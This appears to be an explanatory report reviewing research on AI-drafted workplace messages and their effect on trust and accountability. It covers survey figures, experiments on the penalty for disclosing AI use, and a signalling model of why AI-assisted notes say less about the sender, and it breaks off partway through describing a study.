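# Does AI-mediated communication at work erode trust and accountability?

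## What AI-mediated communication is, and what trust and accountability mean

AI-mediated communication is communication between people in which a computer system modifies, augments or generates messages on a communicator's behalf. At work, it is mostly routine. For example, a manager who wants to congratulate an employee on winning a contract types two lines into a chatbot. It returns a warm paragraph, and she changes a word and sends it under her own name. The employee is pleased. A week later, a colleague tells him that the manager writes all her congratulations this way.

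Suppose an employee learns that his manager used a chatbot to write a paragraph praising his work. He might doubt her kindness or her honesty, but the paragraph may be better than anything she would have written unaided, so he may not have lost anything. If it credits him with a negotiation that someone else on the team handled, somebody has to answer for that mistake, and the manager can truthfully reply that she never typed the sentence. The next time he disagrees with her, he may wonder whether a frank email is worth the trouble if she will only paste it into the same chatbot. Researchers have studied trust, accountability and disagreement in such exchanges since the late 2010s. Their answers conflict, partly because they have measured different things under the same names.

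### What the software does

The definition comes from Hancock, Naaman and Levy, in *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020). Their typical example was Gmail's smart reply, which offers three ready-made answers to an email, but their definition is broad enough to cover later chatbots. It excludes talking to a voice assistant such as Siri, because the assistant doesn't represent another person. It also excludes the algorithms that rank a news feed or filter spam, because they support communication only indirectly.

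Hancock and colleagues sort these tools by how much the AI changes (from one spelling to the whole message), the medium, the AI's goal (such as making the sender appear trustworthy or dominant), how much it does without supervision, and whether it works for the sender or the recipient. Most workplace uses fall into four roles.

In drafting, the most familiar form of AI-mediated communication, software suggests or writes the words, and a person reads them, perhaps edits them, and sends them. In summarising, software condenses a long thread or a meeting for a recipient, who reads the summary instead of what colleagues wrote or said, often without those colleagues knowing. In delegation, an AI system acts or speaks for someone with little or no checking of each message. Hancock and colleagues compare this to the relation between a principal and an agent, in which one party authorises another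 to act for it. Their examples range from automated birthday wishes to scheduling appointments.

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate or discipline workers. It fits the definition of AI-mediated communication less well, because there may be no human communicator behind the message when a program schedules a shift or issues a warning. But it raises the same questions about trust and accountability more sharply, since workers get from a program what a manager used to tell them in person, and may not know whom to argue with.

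### How common it is at work

Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports survey results showing that, as of August 2026, 16% of American employees used AI in their jobs every day, 32% used it at least a few times a week, and 53% used it at least a few times a year. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* puts the figures a year earlier at 10%, 23% and 45%. Daily use varies widely by industry. It is 44% in technology, 29% in finance, and as low as 8% in other industries.

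Estimates of AI use at work are lower when surveys ask stricter questions. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) used a survey of 38,375 US adults and found that 45% of workers use AI for work at least once a month. The GenAI Adoption Tracker, a national survey series, found nearly the same share for generative AI in May 2026. According to Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, the tracker also estimated that these tools account for only 6.3% of working hours. Many people therefore use AI at work, but most of them use it for a small part of the day.

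It is harder to establish how much of this use is communication. In *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, Kemp found that writing and editing was the most common use in the second quarter of 2026, reported by 51% of AI users, just ahead of search and research. Since 52% of employees used AI that quarter, about 27% of employees (0.51 × 0.52) used it to write or edit. That includes work on reports and web copy as well as messages to colleagues, and the figures are shares of people, not of messages.

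Kemp (2026) found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent users say they spend less time writing since they took up AI, while most notice no change in collaboration. These are the users' own impressions, and the people who read their messages might give a different account.

### Trust and its three grounds

Most research on trust at work starts from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). The paper defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another person's actions, based on the expectation that they will do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control them. Under this definition, trust requires something to be at stake.

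This rules out some things that look like trust. An employee may cooperate smoothly with a colleague he distrusts, because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. Predictability is not enough either. A boss who always "shoots the messenger" is perfectly predictable, and for that very reason nobody will take the risk of bringing her bad news. (Bringing bad news, or disagreeing with a superior, is itself an act of trust on this definition.)

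Mayer and colleagues reduce trustworthiness to three qualities, which are ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a company might trust an engineer's calculations and still not let him call an important customer. Benevolence is the wish to do good to the other person for reasons beyond one's own profit. Integrity is adherence to principles that the other person finds acceptable. A person can have some of these qualities without the others. A potential mentor may be highly able and known for his integrity but have no attachment to a junior employee, who would then be unwise to confess mistakes to him. Mayer and colleagues also propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, before either side has much evidence of benevolence, and that benevolence matters more as time passes. Some people are also more willing to trust than others, whoever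 they are dealing with.

The manager's email could affect how the employee judges all three qualities. Its polish may raise his opinion of her ability, at least until he learns that she used a chatbot. A congratulation is meant to show goodwill, but ten seconds of typing is weak evidence of it. He will question her integrity only if he feels that she passed off the software's words as her own. A researcher who asks him about her competence could therefore get a different answer from one who asks about her warmth, even though both are asking about the same email.

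### Accountability, responsibility and blame

The standard account of accountability is Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which deals with public bodies in the European Union but applies easily to an office. For Bovens, someone (the actor) is accountable when he or she must explain and defend his or her conduct to a person or body that Bovens calls the forum. The forum can question the actor and judge the conduct, and the actor may suffer consequences. At work the forum is usually a superior, but it can also be a court or a professional body. The actor doesn't have to be penalised, but Bovens argues that without the possibility of consequences, the actor is merely providing information.

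Disclosure, meaning telling the recipient that AI was used, is therefore not enough for accountability. Bovens makes the same point about transparency in general, which does not necessarily involve scrutiny by anyone in particular. A "drafted with AI" note at the end of an email informs the reader but does not require anyone to explain anything.

Responsibility attribution is narrower than accountability. It is how much responsibility for an outcome people assign to each party, including the AI. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes a definition by Olsen in which accountability includes establishing the facts, assigning causality and responsibility, applying standards to the conduct and having the means to sanction it. Blame is narrower still, and means judging someone adversely for a bad result.

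The misplaced credit in the manager's email shows how these can diverge. The colleague whose work went unmentioned may blame the chatbot for most of the error and the manager only a little, for not checking. The manager's director can still call her in to explain it. The chatbot can also produce an explanation on request, but unlike the manager, it can't lose a job over the error.

Large organisations had a version of this difficulty long before AI. Bovens describes the "problem of many hands", in which so many people work on a policy that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. Drafting software adds another contributor to even a two-line email. Experiments can test whether people then shift blame from the sender to the software, an effect that researchers call the moral crumple zone.

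### Two effects, and the sum that joins them

AI can alter trust in two ways. It changes the message, and a reader who knows or suspects that AI was used may judge the sender differently, even if the wording is the same as it would have been without AI.

Joyce Hatzidakis, a high school art teacher in California, gives an example of the first effect. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that she drafts notes to parents quickly without worrying about the wording, tells a chatbot what tone she wants, and is "definitely getting less parent complaints". This is one teacher's impression, but it is plausible. But the new wording is not necessarily better. Hancock and colleagues cite evidence that early smart replies were excessively cheerful, and a reply such as "sounds great!" does not suit every occasion.

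The second effect is the AI penalty, which *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, 2026) defines as the lower rating a sender receives when the recipient believes AI was used, with the text held constant. It depends on a distinction that *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) draws between judging a message and judging its sender. A friend's hasty, typo-filled text may annoy the reader without harming the friend's reputation for kindness. With AI, the reader may instead admire an email but think less of its sender.

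The two effects combine in a simple sum. Let *G* be the gain in trust from better text, *P* the AI penalty, and *p* the chance that the recipient believes AI was used. Then

net change in trust = *G* − *p* × *P*

In an invented example, the manager would score 60 out of 100 for trust with her own clumsy note and 66 with the chatbot's version, if the reader didn't suspect AI. That is a gain of 6 points, but she would lose 15 if the reader believed she had used AI.

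| Chance that the recipient believes AI was used | Expected penalty | Net change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +6 |
| 20% | 3 | +3 |
| 40% | 6 | 0 |
| 60% | 9 | −3 |
| 100% (she tells him, and he believes her) | 15 | −9 |

The break-even level of suspicion is *G* divided by *P*, here 40%. Below it she gains by using the chatbot, and above it she would have done better with her own clumsy note, even though the tool, the text and the reader are the same.

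The sum is simplified because it ignores that readers can also suspect AI where there was none. If the employee would have put the chance of AI at 10% even for the unaided note, that note already carried an expected penalty of 1.5 points, and the net change in the 20% row rises from 3 to 4.5. *G* and *P* can also vary with the message. Hancock and colleagues observe that people widely accept AI for making a message clearer, as with auto-correct or translation, but that its use for managing the impression one makes is less settled. The penalty would probably be small for a note about a meeting time and larger for condolences.

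### How researchers measure the effects

Each of the main research methods measures a different part of the sum. In a vignette experiment, participants read an invented situation, varied at random, and rate the people in it. Sahebi and colleagues showed each of 547 people a work email or social media post supporting remote work, from someone called "JT". They told each participant that JT had written it alone, that JT had used an AI tool to refine it, or that an AI tool had written all of it, and excluded anyone who failed a check on who the author was. The text was the same in every condition within each medium, so *G* is zero. Everyone in the AI conditions was told about the AI, so *p* is as near to 1 as the researchers could make it. The experiment therefore isolates the penalty. Khadpe and colleagues favour invented scenarios because they allow this control. The drawback is that participants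 don't have to keep working with the person they rate.

In live-conversation experiments, researchers connect two real people, give one or both of them AI suggestions, and ask each to rate the other afterwards. The tool can change both what people write and what they suspect.

A trust game measures trust through decisions about money instead of ratings. One player can gain by relying on the other, who can profit by betraying that reliance. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to take a risk, which they distinguish from actually taking it. A questionnaire measures the willingness, while a trust game measures the risk-taking. Someone may rate a sender lower and still hand over the money, so lower ratings need not lead to different behaviour.

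Field studies follow employees in real organisations, where they exchange real messages and have bosses who can promote or dismiss them. These studies come closest to measuring the net change. But unless the firm assigns the tool at random, the employees who use it may differ from those who do not, which makes it hard to separate the software's effects from those differences.

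## How people judge a colleague known to have used AI

For *Professionalism and Trustworthiness in AI-Assisted Workplace Writing* (2025), business communication researchers Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman surveyed 1,158 full-time American professionals who spent at least half their working time at a computer. Each participant read one of eight versions of an email congratulating a team on reaching its goals. According to *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere* (Dolan, 2025), the sender was either the participant or their supervisor, and the AI's role ranged from light editing to writing most of the message from a short prompt, which some participants also saw. The researchers highlighted for participants the passages that AI had written or edited (USC Marshall, *AI-Assisted Emails May Put Trustworthiness at Risk in Workplace Communications*).

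In the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*, 83% of participants thought a supervisor was sincere when the supervisor had used AI lightly, but between 40% and 52% did when the supervisor had used it heavily. About 93% regarded the supervisor as the author of the lightly edited email, but only 25% did when AI had written most of it and they couldn't see the prompt.

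Readers found the heavily assisted emails no less effective, and sometimes slightly more effective. But their opinion of the sender may have affected their opinion of the text, because the share who called the supervisor's email professional fell from 95% to about 70%. Most participants said they were comfortable with a boss using AI for such a message. Others called it lazy or dishonest, and Cardon told Dolan that the intensity of feeling was the biggest surprise. People can evidently accept a practice and still think less of the person who follows it, which a firm would miss if it asked its staff only whether AI-written emails were acceptable.

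The experiment didn't include a message written without AI, so it can't show whether light editing, the lowest level of AI use it tested, makes people judge the sender more harshly. Participants also read different versions of the email, so some of the drop may come from the wording rather than from knowing that AI wrote it.

### Editing, ghostwriting and the kind of message

Sahebi and colleagues supply the missing comparison by telling some participants that JT had written the text without AI. Participants rated how dependable, honest, reliable, sincere and trustworthy JT seemed on a scale from 1 to 7. These are the average scores.

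| Who wrote the text | Work email | Social media post |
|---|---|---|
| JT alone | 5.53 | 5.59 |
| JT, with AI help | 5.38 | 4.80 |
| AI alone | 4.11 | 4.15 |

In the work email, AI help lowered JT's score by 0.15 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two groups had only 100 and 87 members, however, and a rough calculation from their averages and spreads puts the effect between a slight gain and a loss of about 0.4 points. The result therefore rules out a large penalty for AI help at work, but not a small one. On social media, the same help lowered JT's score by 0.79 points.

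The loss of about 1.4 points in the bottom row came when participants learned that an AI tool had written the text without any help or oversight from JT, who had apparently not even read it. This is closer to delegating the writing than to drafting with AI. The manager who types two lines into a chatbot and changes a word in the result falls somewhere between JT's two uses of AI. Cardon and Coman's heavily assisted supervisor is a closer match for her than JT is in either case.

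Sahebi and colleagues suggest that people judge AI help with a social media post more harshly than help with an email because they expect personal expression on social media and treat AI at work as a tool for productivity. But JT's email argued for remote work and was not meant to comfort or thank anyone. People's judgments may therefore depend on whether a message is personal or practical, rather than on whether it is written for work. That would explain why a congratulation from a boss did so badly in Cardon and Coman's survey while JT's assisted email did so well.

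The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes studies in which people judged someone who used AI for personal messages to be less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier, even when the user finished the message personally, gave good reasons for using AI and was honest about it. Using AI to write code or organise a schedule drew far less criticism. Sahebi and colleagues cite an earlier study by Glikson and Asscher, *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context* (2023), in which apology emails seemed less authentic when the sender had used AI tools, and readers were less willing to forgive. Employees who write in a second language have an obvious reason to want help with an apology, but they may be judged more harshly for using AI to get it.

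A message can seem competent even when the sender discloses using AI. *Perceptions of Professionalism and Authenticity in AI-Assisted Writing*, an earlier study of 887 working adults by Coman and Cardon, compared three types of message, with and without disclosure. Participants generally viewed the AI-generated text favourably in every condition, but disclosure lowered ratings for sincerity and caring. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the sender's perceived goodwill and integrity suffered more than their perceived ability.

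### One's own use and other people's

In half the versions of Cardon and Coman's experiment, participants imagined that they had sent the message themselves. These participants gave similar ratings whether AI had done a little of the writing or most of it, Coman told the University of Florida. When the sender was a supervisor, the amount mattered a great deal. According to USC Marshall, Cardon thinks this is because people assume they would read through their own email and make sure it sounded like them, but imagine that a manager wouldn't bother to think the message through.

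This is partly reasonable, because a sender knows how long she spent on a message and whether she meant it, while the reader has to guess. But Cardon and Coman's participants only imagined sending the email, so they were giving themselves credit for care they had not taken.

People are not always more lenient about their own AI use. Setionago (2026), in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*, describes two online studies that Zoe Purcell and colleagues carried out in 2021 and 2022, with 477 British and 765 American adults. The examples included tools that change a person's voice or face on video as well as tools for text. Participants found AI use slightly more acceptable in other people than in themselves, the opposite of what one would expect from Cardon and Coman. Both findings can hold, because a person can approve of AI use in general and still resent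 a particular email. Purcell and colleagues asked about unspecified "others" who had no power over the participant and had sent no message, while Cardon and Coman asked about a boss who had sent one.

Purcell's American participants also rated the likelihood that others would use such tools at 71 out of 100 on average, and their own likelihood at 40. Unless the sample was unusual, the two averages should be similar, so participants either overestimated how likely others were to use AI or understated how likely they were to use it themselves.

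People expect colleagues to judge them for using AI. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, began by asking 497 participants to imagine completing a work task with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard tool. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to think them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and were less willing to tell anyone which tool they had used. People may therefore hide their AI use even if they see nothing wrong with it.

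### Laziness, competence and hiring

Reif and colleagues then tested whether the fear was justified. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes the remaining three experiments. In one of them, 1,215 participants read short descriptions of employees who had received help from AI, help from a human colleague, or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than either of the other groups. The difference between AI users and employees helped by a colleague suggests that participants were not simply marking down anyone who needed help. Reif and colleagues used 384 descriptions, which varied the employee's age, gender and occupation, and the penalty did not depend on any of them.

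Their third experiment attached money to the judgement. A first group of 801 people completed a visual task and reported how often they used AI. Then 1,718 others, playing hiring managers, chose between a candidate who used AI every day and one who never did, knowing that their own pay would depend on how well the chosen candidate had performed. Managers who did not use AI favoured the candidate who didn't use it either. Managers who used AI often were more likely to pick the daily user. A single average for the whole group would have hidden these opposite preferences. (Choosing a candidate is also a bet on skill more than on honesty, and trust games test the second kind of bet more directly.)

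In the last experiment, 1,006 participants judged how well candidates suited a manual task, such as handwriting notes, or a digital one, such as sending personalised emails. Some candidates regularly used AI and others used conventional software such as Microsoft Office. Participants who didn't use AI themselves tended to see the AI users as lazy and therefore a poor fit, especially for manual work. For digital work well suited to AI, however, participants thought the AI users were a slightly better fit.

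A personalised email was the task where AI did no harm, even though Cardon and Coman's participants thought poorly of an AI-written congratulation. But participants in the two experiments had different roles. Someone hiring a person to send personalised emails wants good emails sent quickly, while the recipient wants to know whether the sender cares. A director might therefore be pleased with a manager's efficiency while the manager's team is offended by the same messages.

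The harsher judgements may also affect how colleagues treat an AI user. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* reports that coworkers stigmatise employees who work with AI as dependent on it, and help them less. Losing that help could matter more to the employee than being rated less diligent.

### The disclosure dilemma

In all thirteen experiments in Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann's *The transparency dilemma* (2025), participants placed less trust in those who disclosed using AI. In the basic comparison, participants assessed either someone who disclosed AI use or someone who did not, and reported how much they trusted that person. The roles included supervisors, subordinates, professors, analysts and designers, and at least one experiment concerned investment funds. The tasks ranged from routine emails and application letters to estimating tax refunds.

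Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports the drop in trust in three cases from the project, which had more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI, and clients trusted a graphic designer who disclosed using AI 20% less. These percentages are hard to interpret alone because they depend on where the rating scale starts and how widely people's answers vary. For a rough comparison, a 15% drop in a later experiment by Schilke and Reimann equalled 0.46 standard deviations, a moderate effect. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen participant who saw no disclosure would be more trusting than a randomly chosen participant who saw one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if disclosure made no difference.

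Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use lowered trust even when the employee said that AI had only done the proofreading or that a human had reviewed the output. It made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so an employee can't avoid the loss of trust by saying that company policy required the disclosure. Disclosure lowered trust even when people already knew about the AI.

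The proofreading statement failed, yet JT's AI-assisted work email lost almost nothing. This may be because different people disclosed the AI use. Sahebi and colleagues told participants about it themselves, in a neutral sentence after the text, while Schilke and Reimann mostly studied people who disclosed their own use. When a sender volunteers that she used AI "only for proofreading," readers may wonder why she brought it up. The comparison groups also differed, since JT's human-written email came with an assurance that he had used no AI, which may itself have made some readers suspicious. Neither explanation has been separated from differences in task and audience, so there isn't enough evidence to promise employees that disclosing light editing is safe.

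Schilke told Ober that trust falls further when a third party exposes someone's AI use, for instance with an AI detector, than when the user discloses it. The manager's colleague exposed her by telling the employee that she writes her congratulations with AI.

The sender therefore faces a gamble. Let *D* be the trust she loses by disclosing, *E* the larger amount she loses if someone exposes her, and *q* the chance of exposure. Staying silent has an expected cost of *q* × *E*, so disclosure is the better choice for her own reputation only when

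*q* > *D* / *E*

Suppose a sender loses 15 points by disclosing that she used AI and 25 if she is exposed. She should then disclose only if the chance of exposure is above 60%. For a single email the chance is probably far lower, particularly since recipients rarely suspect AI in everyday messages (Dolan, 2026, *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*). But if each email carries an independent 2% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one of fifty is exposed is 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), and one discovery may cast doubt on the other forty-nine. The calculation also leaves out the recipient, who may have a good claim to know even when disclosure isn't best for the sender.

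Recipients say they want to know whether a writer used AI. When Sahebi and colleagues asked participants how important it is to disclose AI help with writing, the average answer was 5.40 out of 7. They also asked how participants would view a text that carried such a disclosure, on a scale from 1 (much more negatively) to 7 (much more positively), with 4 meaning no different. The average was 4.17, whereas Sahebi and colleagues had expected it to be below 4. They concluded that there is a "disclosure paradox", in which people demand disclosure, believe it won't bias them, and then penalise those who disclose.

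For work emails, the evidence for this paradox is weaker than the name suggests. Sahebi and colleagues asked participants to predict how they would react to someone who had used AI to help write a text. The matching case is JT's assisted work email, where the penalty was small and not significant, so their forecast was roughly right. Their forecast was wrong for assisted social media posts. The biggest penalties were for text that AI had written alone, which the question didn't cover. Sahebi and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred the paradox by comparing general opinions with reactions to particular texts, and did not test it directly.

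A better-supported reason for the dilemma comes from Purcell's two studies. When participants rated open and secret AI use side by side, they preferred open use by 3.41 to 2.72 on a five-point scale. When separate groups rated them, the scores were closer, at 57 and 54 out of 100, and the difference was not significant, as Setionago reports. A colleague who reads a "drafted with AI" note is in the second situation. She has no secretly AI-written email to compare it with, so she notices the AI use more than the sender's openness.

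Readers may also not take in the note. Sahebi and colleagues asked participants who had written the text they had just read, and 18% of those in the AI-assisted condition and 22% in the AI-only condition answered incorrectly. Most of them named a human, so about one person in six in each condition believed a human was the sole author despite being told about the AI. Including these people's ratings in the analysis did not change the conclusions.

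### Typicality, commitment and authenticity

In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann proposed that honestly disclosing AI use lowers trust because it makes the sender's conduct seem less legitimate, meaning less proper for the setting. They divide perceived legitimacy into three parts. Typicality is whether the person is doing the job in the usual way. Commitment is whether the person is putting in effort and taking responsibility. Authenticity is whether the work is sincere and reflects the person's own judgement.

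On this account, the judgements come in order. The reader first notices, quickly and without much thought, that using AI is unusual. This prompts the reader to ask whether the sender is avoiding work and whether the words are really the sender's own. Doubts about commitment and authenticity then reduce trust. A reader who sees nothing unusual may never ask these questions.

To test this, Schilke and Reimann asked 94 participants to imagine working for a warehouse company and read a notice in which the managing director dismissed a coworker. Half saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the other half saw a loading wheel and no mention of AI. Participants then rated the director's typicality, commitment and authenticity, and answered four questions about trust, such as whether they would give him a critical task even if they couldn't monitor him. Average trust was 2.81 without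 disclosure and 2.38 with it. This is the drop of 0.46 standard deviations mentioned above, although with so few participants the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.87. A second experiment with the same design produced the same pattern.

Disclosure lowered ratings of typicality, commitment and authenticity, and the statistics fit the proposed order. When Schilke and Reimann analysed all three ratings together, typicality had almost no separate link with trust. This would happen if typicality affected trust only through commitment and authenticity, but also if it had no effect and merely tended to fall along with them. Random assignment shows that disclosure caused the changes, but not that one change caused the next, because Schilke and Reimann measured the three judgements without manipulating them, a limit they acknowledge. An experimenter could test the order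 by telling some readers that every director in the industry drafts such letters with AI and telling others that hardly any do.

Schilke and Reimann's other evidence is more suggestive than conclusive. They asked 130 people to imagine an acquaintance in human resources who uses ChatGPT to screen job applicants. The 76 who had concerns explained them in writing, under three headings. Some wrote that the practice was not yet normal, some that she was "taking the easy route", and some that it was insincere to treat applicants this way. These answers fit the categories of typicality, commitment and authenticity, but the questions had encouraged this. The moral question, for example, defined moral legitimacy partly as being sincere, which invited answers about sincerity. The other 54 people (42%) had no concerns, which is easy to overlook because Schilke and Reimann did not ask them to elaborate.

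Still, the account fits several results that otherwise look unconnected. Congratulations, apologies and dismissals all call for personal effort, so doubts about commitment and authenticity hurt the sender more there than in a scheduling note. The account also fits Reif and colleagues' finding that the penalty disappears for suitable digital tasks, if people consider AI a normal tool for that work.

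Schilke and Reimann recommend making AI use normal, signalling effort and demonstrating human ownership of the work. Their earlier experiments show that saying a human reviewed the text isn't enough. A lazy sender can say so as easily as a careful one. The manager might do better to mention a detail that only someone who had followed the negotiation would know.

### Strangers and colleagues

Almost all these experiments measure first impressions of a stranger. This isolates the effect of knowing that someone used AI, but also makes that knowledge unusually prominent. A participant who knows only two things about JT, that he favours remote work and that he used AI, will give the AI use more weight than would a colleague who has shared an office with him for six years. One participant in Sahebi and colleagues' study objected that a single work email revealed very little about JT as a person,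 whether or not he had used AI.

Reif made the same point to Dolan, saying that her experiments can't show how opinions would change if someone with a long reputation for hard work started using AI, and that the effect might be weaker between people who know each other. A simple model shows why. Suppose the employee's trust in his manager is the average score of all his dealings with her, and each has scored 70 points so far. An AI-written email that scores only 40 lowers the average by 10 points if it is their third exchange, but by 1.5 points if it is their twentieth.

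The opposite could also happen. If he learns that she has always used the chatbot, he may think less of every kind message she ever sent, and a longer relationship means more messages to reconsider. He may also feel more let down by her than he would by a stranger. Schilke and Reimann list established relationships among the questions their work leaves open. One-shot ratings are therefore most informative about job applicants, new clients and colleagues in distant offices, and less informative about a team that has worked together for years.

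### Whether the penalty will shrink

If unfamiliarity with AI causes the penalty, people who use AI themselves should impose a smaller one, but studies disagree on whether they do. Reif and colleagues found that frequent users were less likely to call other users lazy and more likely to hire them. Schilke and Reimann, however, report in EGADE's *I Use AI at Work* that neither familiarity with AI nor frequent use reduced the loss of trust. Favourable attitudes to technology and a belief that AI is accurate reduced it but, according to *The transparency dilemma*, did not eliminate it.

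The two teams asked about different things, which may explain some of the conflict between their findings. Someone who uses a chatbot every day knows that doing so isn't necessarily lazy, and that it can take several attempts to get a decent paragraph. But that gives her no reason to think a colleague's warm words were sincere, and if she has used a chatbot for such messages herself, she knows how little feeling they require. Comparing users with non-users can't show that using AI changes people's minds, because people who already approve of AI are more likely to start using it.

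Younger people may judge AI use more harshly than older people do. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 participants assessed fictional advertisements for family doctors. They thought doctors who used AI were less warm and less competent than doctors who never did, and the effect was stronger among younger participants. The study looked at how people judge doctors rather than colleagues, but its result counts against the idea that the penalty will disappear as younger people replace older ones at work.

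Schilke and Reimann argue that the penalty depends on whether the reader thinks AI use is normal for the job, and people can think so without using AI themselves. Some of Sahebi and colleagues' participants already thought it was normal, and one remarked that everyone now uses AI for writing. If Schilke and Reimann are right, the penalty for an ordinary work email should shrink as AI use at work spreads. The negligible penalty for AI help in JT's email may be an early sign of this. But in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, written for the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether the penalty will fade. The most direct test would be to repeat the experiment every year with new participants and the same wording.

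Personal messages may be different. Printed greeting cards are normal, and people don't usually think less of a colleague for sending one. But they look to the handwritten line, not the printed verse, for evidence of what the colleague feels.

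## Why an AI-assisted message says less about its sender

A handwritten line on a greeting card is evidence of feeling because a colleague who felt nothing would probably not have bothered to write it. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence turned this reasoning into a theory of signalling. He argued that an action reveals a hidden quality when it is harder for people who lack the quality than for people who have it. In his main example, education, a degree can show an employer that an applicant is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people would have found it too hard to finish. A task that is equally hard for everyone reveals nothing about the people who complete it, however hard it is.

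AI makes a good message easier for everyone to write, and it saves the most effort for people who would have struggled to write one.

### Two managers and a chatbot

Suppose half the managers in a firm care about their staff and half don't, and the staff can't tell which are which. A caring manager needs 5 minutes to write a thoughtful congratulation, because she followed the work and knows what to praise. An indifferent manager needs 30 minutes, because he has to find out what the employee did. Each would spend up to 20 minutes to be thought caring, so only the caring manager writes one. An employee who receives such a note can be sure that the manager cares.

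With a chatbot, the note takes her 1 minute and him 2. If employees still took the note as proof that a manager cares, he would gain 20 minutes' worth of reputation for 2 minutes' work, so he sends one too. Once both managers send notes, an employee can again infer only a 50% chance that the manager cares. In the table, being thought 50% likely to care is worth 10 minutes, half as much as being thought certain to care.

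| | Minutes spent | Employee's belief that the manager cares | Net benefit in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring manager, no chatbot | 5 | 100% | +15 |
| Indifferent manager, no chatbot | 0 (no note) | 0% | 0 |
| Caring manager, chatbot | 1 | 50% | +9 |
| Indifferent manager, chatbot | 2 | 50% | +8 |

The caring manager saves 4 minutes by using AI but still ends up worse off, because her note no longer sets her apart. She does even worse if she keeps writing her own notes. Other people's use of AI has lowered the value of those notes too, because the employee can't see how she wrote them. The manager then spends 5 minutes on a note worth 10.

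Real cases will usually be less extreme. If only half the indifferent managers use the chatbot to write a note, two thirds of the notes come from managers who care, so a note is still some evidence of caring.

The caring manager can try to set herself apart again. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models two ways of doing so, through more impressive writing or through evidence that AI can't easily supply, such as a supervised work trial. Better writing can take her more time than she needed before AI. Suppose an indifferent manager needs 4 minutes to write each specific, well-chosen compliment, and having to write five is enough to put him off. If a chatbot cuts this to 1 minute, it takes twenty compliments to put him off. Even if the caring manager's time per compliment falls from 2 minutes to 0.8, her total rises from 10 minutes to 16. The employee can still identify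 her, but she works harder for the same recognition. Vaccari shows that AI can reduce overall welfare in this way even when signals still reveal everyone's ability. Khadpe and colleagues expect a similar race in everyday messages, with people expressing more and more warmth to make the same impression.

Evidence that AI can't supply may take less effort to provide. The caring manager could walk over to the employee's desk and ask how he won the negotiation. If the conversation takes her 5 minutes but would take an indifferent manager 25 minutes of preparation and awkwardness, only she will have it. However, each sender in Vaccari's model can provide only a limited amount of this evidence, and the same is true in offices, where a manager with sixty staff in four time zones can't visit many desks.

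### Weaker evidence of warmth

Spence's theory assumes that readers draw sensible conclusions from how hard a message was to produce. Khadpe and colleagues tested how readers actually interpret an AI label. People might give the sender of an AI-assisted apology a lower rating because they see AI use as a sign of coldness, or because they see the apology as weaker evidence of warmth. These explanations predict different ratings for unpleasant messages. If AI use is a sign of coldness, someone who blames a friend with AI's help should seem colder than someone who does it without AI. If AI use only weakens the evidence, he should seem less cold.

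In the first study, 119 participants imagined helping to organise a neighbourhood event that drew harsh criticism. A friend called John then sent a text that either apologised for the failure or blamed the participant for it. ChatGPT had written both texts, but only half the participants saw a label stating that parts of the message were written with the help of AI. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to communicate as John did (*W*), and how likely a cold person would be to do so (*C*). Khadpe and colleagues combined the two ratings into a score for diagnosticity, meaning how much a message helps a reader tell one kind of sender from another:

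signal validity for warmth = *W* / (*W* + *C*)

If a participant answers 9 for a warm person and 3 for a cold one, the score is 0.75, and the message points to warmth. A score of 0.50 means the message doesn't help tell the two apart, and a lower score means it points to coldness. The apology averaged 0.75 and the blame averaged 0.39 without a label, and both averaged 0.50 with one.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows what such scores would mean if they were real probabilities. Let *m* be the reader's belief, before the message arrives, that John is warm. Afterwards it should be

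(*m* × *W*) / (*m* × *W* + (1 − *m*) × *C*)

A reader who starts at 50% would move to 75% after the unlabelled apology and stay at 50% after the labelled one. A reader who is already 90% sure of John would move to 96% or stay at 90%. This calculation therefore also suggests a smaller penalty between people who know each other.

The scores are ratings, though, not probabilities. A rating of 9 means "extremely likely", not 90%, and because the scale starts at 1, the score can't fall below 0.1 or rise above 0.9. Individual scores varied almost as much with the label as without it, so some readers must have associated the labelled apology with warmth and others with coldness. An average of 0.50 therefore doesn't mean that every reader found the labelled apology uninformative.

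The groups were also small, with 29 or 30 people in each. The drop for apologies was statistically significant, but the change for blame was not significant on its own (*p* = 0.21). This is the study's weak point, because blame is the case where the two explanations make opposite predictions.

Khadpe and colleagues therefore ran a second study, in which 280 participants rated John's warmth from 1 to 7 after he thanked them, apologised, bragged or blamed them.

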